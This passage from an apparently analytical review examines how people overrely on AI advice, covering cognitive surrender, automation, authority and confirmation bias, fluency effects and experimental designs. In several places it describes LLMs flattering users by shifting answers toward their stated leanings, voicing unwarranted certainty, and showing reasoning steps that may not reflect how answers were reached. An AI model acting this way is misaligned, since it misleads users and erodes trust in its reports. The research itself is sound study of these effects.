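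#### Whether "cognitive surrender" is a new idea

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour they observed "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task, such as a calculation, but keeps thinking about the whole. They also distinguish it from automation bias, which they associate with specific errors of omission and commission. They describe surrender as a broader dependence in which a person stops deliberating altogether.

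Mosier and colleagues originally defined automation bias as a replacement for careful checking, which is already close to what Shaw and Nave mean by surrender. Shaw and Nave's term has the advantage of covering cases where the machine is right, since a person who accepts a correct answer without thinking has also failed to check it. They acknowledge that surrender can be sensible when the machine is better than the person.

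Shaw and Nave's experiments don't establish that people had stopped deliberating. They mainly measured people's answers, chatbot use and confidence. Someone who worked on the problem, read the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would have produced the same results as someone who copied the answer without reading the problem. Shaw and Nave argue that feedback helps to distinguish surrender from deference based on beliefs about the AI's accuracy, because feedback should weaken only such deference. With feedback, people rejected wrong answers roughly twice as often, which suggests that such beliefs explained a good part of the behaviour. The remaining acceptance might be surrender, but people had only seven problems in which to learn how often the chatbot was wrong.

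The findings about who followed the chatbot are similarly ambiguous. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to consult it and to accept its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to accept them. People who enjoyed effortful thinking more tended to use the chatbot less, but this trait did not reliably predict whether people accepted its answers once they had asked. If surrender were mainly a reluctance to think, we might expect the trait to predict both.

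### Answers people request and answers they are shown

The 80% acceptance rate in Shaw and Nave's first experiment applies only to people who chose to consult the chatbot. They may have asked because they were stuck or because they trusted AI. Across all problems for which the chatbot would have been wrong, people both consulted it and gave its answer about 42% of the time. Neither figure measures how often people would accept an answer they hadn't asked for, as in Skitka's experiments or at the top of search results.

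Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested both situations. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The advice came from the model Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong on these questions.

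In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could request AI advice. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, when correct answers earned nothing, people who could request advice declined 2% of the questions, compared with 32% for those without AI. In another, which displayed the advice automatically, the figures under the same condition were 1% with AI and 35% without it.

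So the advice had much the same effect either way. The comparison is limited, however, because people who could choose requested advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions, so most of them saw nearly as much advice as the people who had no choice. Requesting advice might matter more where people do it less often, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

#### When "I don't know" is the better answer

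Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model could not answer. If they expected the model to be right 75% of the time, answering was reasonable. In the experiments that paid for accuracy, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" earned nothing, so answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought the answer was more likely right than wrong. Expecting 75% accuracy was plausible, since three more advanced models, including GPT-5.5, often got five of the six questions right.

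People's accuracy and confidence provide stronger evidence of harm. In the third experiment, people without AI who had no money at stake got 28% of the questions right and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, close to their actual accuracy. People who could request advice got 10% right and rated their confidence at 76. The wrong advice must have led some of them to give up answers they knew or could have worked out, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. Even so, someone who only vaguely remembered a film may have been right to trust a normally reliable AI over their own memory.

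Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more questions, but that the increase would be smaller when AI advice was available. They did not find this difference. Money increased the share of questions declined by people with AI from 2% to 8% in the fourth experiment and from 1% to 7% in the fifth, still far below the rates for people without AI. Money also made people request advice less often and answer more accurately when they had it. Marcoccia and colleagues compare this with the earlier experiment in which accountability reduced automation bias, but they did not record whether people checked the advice elsewhere, so people may have searched for the answer, trusted their own memory more or ignored the AI.

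### Relying too little and checking less

People do not always rely heavily on AI. In an experiment with 223 dermatologists, Küper and colleagues found low reliance on an AI's advice about images of skin lesions (*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2025). Low reliance may also explain why the Copenhagen dispatchers gained little from an AI's alerts.

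*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did, but they did not defer to it automatically. In another trial, physicians trained in using AI were still misled by wrong advice from GPT-4o, though the trial's design leaves the cause open to dispute.

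These results are compatible with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The same person can ignore good advice on one case and follow bad advice on another, so a study that includes only one kind of case will find only one of these errors. The timing of the advice may also matter. A doctor who has already reached a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's answer, while one who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent opinion.

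Less human checking does not always make results worse. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with more than 105,000 women. Readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each image without it. The AI reduced the reading workload by 44%, and an early analysis found the same false-positive rate in both groups. Because the trial tested a whole screening system, the many additional cancers found could mask a few additional errors from overreliance. The overall result matters more to a patient than those errors, and the AI probably replaced a good deal of checking that added little.

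People who check AI output less may also lose the ability to check it. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. After the doctors began using AI routinely, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma without its help fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in patients or working conditions could have contributed to the fall. If the loss of skill is real, relying on AI will do the most harm when the AI fails or is unavailable, and short experiments that count only errors made with AI will not measure that harm.

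## Fluent answers and the ways the biases combine

One possible reason people do not check an AI's answer is that it reads well, so its mistakes seldom look like mistakes. Psychologists use the term processing fluency, or fluency, for how easily a person reads and understands something. Readers can mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

### Why easy statements seem true

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) changed the color of written statements to make them easier or harder to read. They asked 229 students whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. On a white screen, some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the others. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything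 that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

That conclusion now looks too broad. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found that people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more inclined to believe them. When Aktepe and Heck combined their two online studies with earlier ones, the effect of colour contrast seemed less robust than researchers had thought. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, varied contrast and repetition independently. Repetition had more influence than contrast on whether people thought a statement was true, but less on how attractive they found it. A chatbot's tidy layout may therefore matter less than how easy its claims are to understand.

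The effect of repetition, known as the illusory truth effect, is better established. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeating a statement raised its judged truth by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The increase was about the same for true and false statements. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that belief rose with the number of repetitions. Fluency is the usual explanation, but repetition may also work by strengthening the links between ideas in memory.

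Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effects of repeating a statement word for word and repeating only its meaning. A user who asks a chatbot the same question in five ways could therefore come to believe the answer more, although the fifth version adds no evidence. The effect of repetition was only 0.10 standard deviations in studies that asked people to judge a statement's truth when they first met it, compared with 0.47 in studies where they just read or heard it. The protection from judging truth straight away seems to fade after about two days.

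It can be reasonable to treat fluency as a sign of truth. *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency* presents experiments on whether people learn what fluency means from how well it has predicted the right answer in the past. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the illusory truth effect reversed after people had learned to associate fluency with falsehood. In a hypothetical example, 60% of accurate explanations by human writers read smoothly but only 30% of inaccurate ones do, so smoothness has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of accuracy. If 98% of an LLM's explanations read smoothly whether they are accurate or not, the ratio is 1, and smoothness should not change the reader's mind. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) uses the term "Fluency Trap" for the habit of trusting fluent text as if it were still hard to produce.

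### Length and confidence in LLM answers

Readers generally find LLM text easy to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and considered the human one more readable only about 30% of the time. They tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one.

Two experiments suggest that ease and polish improve people's opinion of AI text. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) asked people to imagine writing with AI tools that displayed their text at different speeds. They were most comfortable with about 600 words a minute, slightly faster than average reading speed, and rated text shown at that speed highest for quality. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) had AI systems repeatedly rewrite two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive. Readers rated both final versions 0.5 to 1 point more credible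 than the originals on a seven-point scale, although the effect on what they intended to do was weaker. The rewriting also made the cautious text more assertive, so readers may have been responding to its certainty as well as its polish.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, directly tested the effects of length and expressed certainty. Across two experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with an LLM's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, but participants could not see these confidence scores.

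One measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is how often a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, but the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about their reliability that the explanations did not convey.

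People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Part of this overestimate may have been reasonable, because participants could not have known that the selected questions were so hard. Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of the selection correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%.

In the second experiment, each explanation began with a statement that the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. Participants were more confident when the stated certainty was higher. They were also more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and least confident when the model gave no reasons. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. But participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones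 after a long explanation (54%) than after a bare statement of certainty (57%).

This is good evidence that length can create unwarranted confidence, but not direct evidence about fluency. Longer explanations take more effort to read and supply more reasons. Participants may have assumed that a longer explanation reflected more knowledge.

Expressed uncertainty is more useful when it matches the model's actual uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's confidence tracked the models' accuracy better. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

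An LLM's exaggerated certainty can do harm even when its advice helps. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions before and after seeing an LLM's answer. Among those who also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose from about 62% to 70%, while their own average confidence rose from about 69% to 85%.

### Wrong explanations and visible reasoning

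An explanation should help a reader reject a wrong answer if it exposes the mistake, but it can also make the mistake more convincing. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which the latter happened. In medicine, explanations often changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice without helping them tell good advice from bad, and specific explanations seemed to make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. When one explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't".

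The effect depends on the reader. Lack and colleagues describe experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. In these experiments, explanations, including some by LLMs, increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. Lack and colleagues also cite work by Ding and colleagues on citations in chatbot answers as evidence that even random supporting material can increase trust.

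Many recent LLMs generate a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before answering. The extra steps let the model do more computation and often improve its accuracy. Users may see the steps, a summary by a smaller model or just a status message such as "analysing". The displayed steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Lack and colleagues argue that visible steps encourage deference in two stages. The steps resemble human thought, so the user comes to see the system as something that could be trusted to reason. The user then defers if they also believe that the system reasons better than they do. As an example of why the second belief matters, they note that people can think, but most are the wrong people to ask to calculate a drug dose. They add that users may generalise too far, for instance by assuming that a system good at detecting pneumonia is good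 at diagnosis in general.

Lack and colleagues argue for this account but ran no experiment, and they describe much of the evidence from everyday use as anecdotal. The medical studies they cite mostly concern other kinds of explanation, so those studies give stronger support to the claim that explanations can mislead than to the claim that visible reasoning makes AI systems seem superior.

Their recommendation to discourage explanations aimed at users also goes further than the argument requires. A reader can check a proof or calculation line by line, and if every line is right, it doesn't matter whether the model reached its answer that way. The danger is greatest when readers cannot judge the steps but still take them as evidence that the answer is right. This would explain why the experienced doctors did better than the lay people.

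### How fluency could strengthen each bias

Fluency could strengthen authority bias by making a source seem competent. The experiments on display speed and repeated rewriting offer some support, since they found higher ratings for quality and credibility. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* suggests why fluency might matter more with chatbots than with people. A chatbot lacks a human expert's hesitations, as Lange noted, and it also has no personal reputation or visible stake in what it claims, so readers rely more on the quality of the writing.

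The link between fluency and automation bias has less support. A clumsy sentence or an odd claim may make a reader pause and check another source, so smooth text could reduce checking. But the experiments on LLM text described above measured what people thought of the text, not whether they checked it. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to its sources, but people might click just as rarely if the summaries were badly written. A direct test would be to give people the same answer in smooth and clumsy versions and record how often they checked it.

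Ease of reading and quality of argument may have different effects on confirmation bias. Fluency also helps claims that people don't already believe. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, repetition made skeptical claims more believable even to people who accepted climate science. An LLM can favour a prior belief more directly by supplying well-written arguments for it. The experiments on sycophancy support this link, since one-sided facts made people's views more extreme, but they did not test whether the same facts would have had less effect if they were less well written.

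*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* combines these ideas in its central metaphor. A telescope shows what is there, whatever the observer hopes to see, whereas an LLM's answer depends on the question. The review argues that users often build the conclusion they want into their question, then take the answer as independent support. It calls the result "artificial confidence", meaning certainty that comes from the way the conversation works rather than from the evidence. It also cites Taber and Lodge's research, in which the people who knew most about politics showed the strongest bias, apparently because they were best at defending their views. An LLM might give people who know very little the same ability to defend theirs.

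The mirror metaphor is less accurate for ordinary questions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments, an ordinary chatbot drew people away from the answer they were leaning towards. The metaphor fits better when a user explicitly asks for one side of a case, because LLMs often follow such instructions.

### When the AI agrees and when it disagrees

The biases do not always push in the same direction. The table shows their expected effects when a question has two possible answers and the reader already leans towards one.

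| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI agrees with the reader: all three biases favour acceptance | The reader keeps a correct answer, perhaps with too much confidence | The reader keeps a wrong answer and becomes surer of it |
| AI disagrees with the reader: confirmation bias favours rejection, the other two favour acceptance | Confirmation bias leads to underreliance, while the other two help to correct the reader | Confirmation bias protects a correct answer, while the other two lead to overreliance |

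Confirmation bias can improve a decision by making someone hold on to a correct answer. Reducing it would make people more accurate when the AI is right and they are wrong, but could make them less accurate in the reverse case. Disagreeing with the AI may also weaken automation bias, because a surprising answer gives the reader a reason to check. Errors that the reader and the AI share are probably the hardest to catch, because agreement gives the reader no such reason.

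A reader and an AI are more likely to share errors when the reader's opinion influences the AI's answer. Suppose a reader is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 85%, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions, they will agree on 640 and both be wrong on 45 of those, or 7%. Now suppose the AI infers the reader's opinion from the wording of the question and switches to it in a third of the cases where it would have disagreed. They will then agree on 760 questions and both be wrong on 130 of those, or 17%, so the reader will see more agreement, but it will be weaker evidence that the answer is right.

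### When an answer becomes a belief

The table describes the reader's position before a single answer. Once readers accept an answer, it can become part of what they believe, and they may then judge later evidence by how well it fits. If the AI persuades someone to abandon their original view, confirmation bias, which first worked against the AI's answer, then helps to protect it.

People may also forget where the belief came from. Suppose someone has no opinion on a yes-or-no question and accepts the answer of an AI that is right 85% of the time. They should be 85% sure of that answer. If they later forget that it came from the AI, ask the same AI again and count the same answer as independent support, they will become 97% sure without having learned anything new.

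#### Doctors and a mistaken classification

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would correct an AI's classification when they could see evidence against it. They recruited doctors online and asked them to treat an invented disease with a drug still under development. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients in random order. An AI had supposedly classified half as having high sensitivity to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

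The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors after exclusions, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

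| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Doctors followed the labels in both their treatment decisions and their final ratings. Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias led the doctors to accept the labels, and that confirmation bias then led them to give the drug mainly where they expected it to work. A causal illusion may have followed, because people who often see treatment and recovery together tend to overestimate the treatment's effect. Consistent with this, doctors who treated more of the low-sensitivity patients rated the drug as more effective for those patients (the correlation was 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the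 second). These correlations do not establish which caused which.

In the first experiment, the doctors' own treatment choices made the labels look accurate. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 high-sensitivity patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 low-sensitivity ones, because more of them received a drug that worked. To avoid being misled, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients in each group. But 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other were too few to rule out a moderate difference, so some continued belief in the labels was reasonable.

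The ratings of 47 and 68 in the second experiment are harder to justify, because patients recovered equally often with and without the drug. Doctors may have reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered without subtracting the recovery rate of untreated patients. That percentage was 70, and the rating for high-sensitivity patients was close to 70 in both experiments. Doctors treated nearly four-fifths of the high-sensitivity patients, so they had few untreated ones to compare.

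It is less clear how much the AI contributed, because there was no comparison group with labels from another source or with no labels. The same team had found a similar pattern among members of the public in 2025 without explicitly attributing the classification to an AI, so a label from any apparently official source might have the same effect. In the first experiment, doctors who considered the AI more reliable showed no clear tendency to follow its labels more when choosing whom to treat, which gives little support to authority bias as an explanation.

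Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring may have been sensible. Doctors learn to work within tested classification systems, and nobody told the participants whether this one had been tested. The task also left out the medical history and expertise that doctors would normally use to question a label.

The results show that people can keep believing a classification while seeing evidence against it. The results are weaker evidence that the doctors had adopted the AI's classification as their own belief, because the label appeared with every patient and the doctors gave their ratings only at the end. The doctors also chose whom to treat, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of gathering one-sided evidence and misreading it.

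### From a leading question to a firm belief

In a hypothetical case, a man who has been tired for two months suspects that gluten is the cause. He asks a chatbot, "Why does gluten make me so tired?" Confirmation bias has already affected his search, because he assumes the conclusion and asks only for reasons.

The chatbot replies with several well-organised paragraphs on how gluten can cause fatigue in some people and mentions near the end that tiredness has many other causes. Each sentence is true. The man finds the explanation clear and thinks the chatbot must be knowledgeable about medicine, partly because it has always been right about his recipes. This is authority bias, since a good record on recipes is little evidence of its reliability on his symptoms. Before he had a chatbot, he would have read a health service website or asked for a blood test. Now he does neither because he feels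 he has his answer, which is automation bias.

He next asks which foods contain hidden gluten. This question no longer tests the idea, and the answer repeats the original assumption. He gives up bread and feels better within two weeks. Tiredness often comes and goes, and he has also been on holiday, but he credits the diet. Confirmation bias now affects how he interprets the evidence, much as it did for the doctors who credited a useless drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. When he feels tired again in the third week, he decides that a sauce must have contained flour. When he later sees a doctor, he says he can't tolerate gluten and doesn't mention the chatbot. If the real cause is low iron, he has made it harder to find.

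Researchers have tested the effects of slanted searches, long explanations and people's own treatment decisions separately, so their experiments do not show how often one step leads to the next. Asking "What could cause two months of tiredness?" would have given the man more possibilities to consider, but it might not have been enough. In Leung and Urminsky's caffeine study, people who used a balanced search term kept most of their original leaning.

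## Experiments that tell the three biases apart

Researchers can measure how much damage wrong advice does by giving it to people and counting how many follow it. But because all three biases can lead to the same wrong answer, researchers need further comparisons to learn why people followed it.

### A trial without a human adviser

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to question an LLM and evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted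 errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

Physicians with the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

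These averages probably understate the effect on a doctor who read a wrong recommendation, because they appear to cover all six patients and only three had flawed recommendations. If all the harm occurred on those three, the loss on them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so if the others were unaffected, the loss on those three patients was about 40 points among participants who consulted it.

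That would not mean 40% of them got the diagnosis wrong. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the leading diagnosis and the next steps. A doctor who adopted one wrong diagnosis could lose points on several of these.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A mistaken note from a colleague might have done just as much damage. General practitioners often suggest a diagnosis when they refer a patient to hospital. *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier evidence that inaccurate suggestions can cause errors in doctors' reasoning.

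Adding a third group of physicians could answer this objection. They would get the same flawed recommendations, word for word, from a human colleague described as equally accurate. If their average score also fell to about 73%, the AI source would have added nothing to the harm. If it fell only to 80%, about seven points of the loss would be due to the advice coming from an AI.

The trial also needed a group without any advice. Its comparison group received unaltered recommendations, so the trial can't separate the benefit of those recommendations from the harm of the flawed ones. If physicians working alone would have scored 78%, for example, the unaltered recommendations would have raised scores by about seven points and the flawed ones would have lowered them by about five.

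Even with both extra groups, we would not know whether physicians had stopped checking. People may also stop checking when a trusted colleague gives an opinion, so equal losses would show only that the problem is not specific to machines. The problem could still become more common with AI, since few physicians have a colleague who comments on every case.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians who were not experts at the task received correct advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. They made more accurate diagnoses with the AI label, although the label barely affected their ratings of the advice's quality. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment with the same materials, experts at the task rated the AI's advice lower than the human advice. Ratings of advice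 are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do with it. All the advice in the later experiment was correct, so it did not test whether the AI label would also lead physicians to follow wrong advice.

### The same score from an algorithm or from consultants

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) included the human adviser that Qazi and colleagues left out. In three studies in the Netherlands, participants imagined sitting on the board of a secondary school. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two.

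A table showed a short written evaluation of each teacher from the human resources (HR) department, which was positive, mixed or negative, and a score of 4, 6 or 8 out of 10 for the teacher's predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores had proved 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the negative evaluation, so participants who followed the score had to go against the written evidence.

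The next table gives the share of participants who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher. The odds ratio is the odds of dismissal when the score came from the algorithm divided by the odds when it came from the consultants, so a ratio of 1 means the source made no difference.

| Study | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58 to 1.58) |
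| Second: 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75 to 1.80) |
| Third: 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.83) |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias in any of the studies. The evidence against a large effect is good, but a small preference for the algorithm remains possible. When they combined the two studies of citizens, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about two percentage points fewer for the algorithm to about four more.

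However, they defined automation bias as following an algorithm more often than a human when both conflict with the same evidence. In this report's terms, that is mainly a test of authority bias, because it measures whether a machine has more standing than a human expert. It can't show whether participants checked less, since they were given the written evaluations in the same table as the scores and did not have to look for them.

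This may help explain why Skitka and colleagues did find automation bias among their students, who had to look away from a moving target to read the gauges. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest a different reason: people in aviation and healthcare are used to reliable automation, whereas their own participants had little experience of algorithms or had heard about their failures. Both explanations could be right.

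If anything, participants seem to have given the scores too little weight. About four in five citizens dismissed the teacher with the negative evaluation instead. A source that is 95% accurate on a yes-or-no question should shift the odds by a factor of 19, and a paragraph from HR would have to be very informative to outweigh that. But it is unclear what 95% accuracy means for a score out of 10, and participants may not have believed the figure. The scenario also had no correct answer, so we can't tell how many decisions were mistakes.

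#### Advice that matches a stereotype

The second and third studies also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a prejudice. The teacher with the lowest score had a Dutch surname for half of the participants, while for the other half she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc analysed only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second study and 1,203 in the third.

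In the second study, 12.3% of participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when she had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence". The odds ratio was 1.50, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 2.40. The result is significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042, compared with 0.083 on a two-sided test). The researchers had predicted the direction in advance, which supports using a one-sided test, but the evidence is still modest. When they excluded people who had not read the task properly, the gap was similar but no longer statistically significant.

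Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had also expected the effect to be stronger with an algorithm, because people might feel permitted to act on a prejudice when the advice came from a seemingly neutral machine. The estimated effect was instead smaller with the algorithm. The Moroccan surname raised dismissals from 6.2% to 12.9% with the consultants' score and from 10.6% to 11.6% with the algorithm's, but the difference between these increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). They conclude that replacing human advice with an algorithm does not remove selective adherence. That conclusion relies on combining the results for both sources, since the increase with the algorithm alone was only one percentage point.

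The civil servants in the third study did the opposite, dismissing the teacher with the lowest score less often when she had the Moroccan surname (5.0%) than when she had a Dutch one (8.3%). The odds ratio was 0.57, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.91.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this reversal to a national scandal, which they argue made the civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. The Dutch tax authorities had selected childcare benefit claims for investigation using an algorithm that took nationality into account, and officials had wrongly accused many families of fraud. The government resigned over this in mid-January 2021, less than three weeks before the survey began. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

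They offer one piece of evidence for the second part of this explanation. Among the 498 civil servants who said they had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, not a reliable difference. But with so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference, and people who know about government algorithms may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

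The main weakness is that no civil servants did the same task before the scandal. The second and third studies differed in who took part as well as when. The third study also had no attention check, and it used only the version in which the teacher with the lowest score had the best written evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge that civil servants answering through a panel linked to the government may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The scandal could have strengthened that wish, so it may have changed what people were willing to show rather than how they would decide at work. A better test would remind a random half of civil servants of the scandal before they chose.

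### What each part of a design isolates

Together, the two experiments suggest that a more informative one would record what people thought before the advice, vary the source of the advice while keeping everything else about it the same, and vary how easily people can reach the contrary evidence.

#### First judgements and weight of advice

Recording people's first judgement before they see the advice shows whether they changed their minds or already agreed with it. The Dutch participants gave only a final decision, so some of those who appeared to follow the score may have preferred that choice anyway. But writing down a first judgement may make people think harder than usual or defend what they have written. Researchers can check for this by asking only a random half of participants for a first judgement and comparing the two halves' final answers.

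Recording a first judgement also lets researchers vary whether later suggestions agree with it. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* describes an experiment in which researchers removed the most likely diagnosis from a list of suggestions shown to family physicians. Most participants in an earlier experiment had given that diagnosis first, so removing it took away a possible source of reassurance.

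For numerical questions, a first judgement makes it possible to calculate the weight of advice, (final − first)/(advice − first), which Logg and colleagues used to compare algorithms with people. The measure says how far someone moved but not how far they should have moved. Suppose the errors in a person's own estimate have variance $\sigma_s^2$, the errors in the advice have variance $\sigma_a^2$, and the two sets of errors are independent and average zero. If the person gives the advice a weight of *w*, the error in the final estimate has variance

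$$(1-w)^2\sigma_s^2 + w^2\sigma_a^2$$

This is smallest when

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_a^2}$$

If the person's typical error is twice as large as the adviser's, the best weight on the advice is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Someone who moves 60% of the way towards the advice is then relying on it too little. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 50%, and the same person is relying on the advice too much. When the person and the adviser tend to make the same errors, the best weight shifts further towards the more accurate one.

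Averages can also mislead, because an average weight of 50% might mean that everyone moved halfway or that half of the participants copied the advice and half ignored it. Researchers therefore need to check the spread of individual weights. They also need to exclude people whose first estimate equalled the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. Near matches need caution too, because a small change in the final estimate produces a very large weight.

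Yes-or-no questions need a different measure. If participants state their confidence before and after the advice, researchers can compare the change in their log-odds with the change that the source's reliability justifies. Suppose someone thinks answer B is 40% likely, learns that an AI that is right 85% of the time answers B, and moves to 60%. Their odds have risen from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25, but the AI's answer justified a factor of 5.67. On the log scale, they gave the AI's answer about 47% of the weight its reliability justified.

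#### Matched sources and equal accuracy

To measure the effect of a source, researchers need to give participants the same advice, containing the same mistake, under different labels. Comparing an expert with an ordinary person, or peer, shows the effect of standing. Comparing an AI with an expert shows whether people treat a machine differently from a human with similar standing. If a study compares only an AI and an expert, as the Dutch studies did, finding no difference could mean either that neither has undue influence or that both have the same amount.

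Telling participants that every source is equally accurate removes the usual reason to prefer an expert to a peer. If they know that both are right 75% of the time on these questions, any remaining preference for the expert is unjustified.

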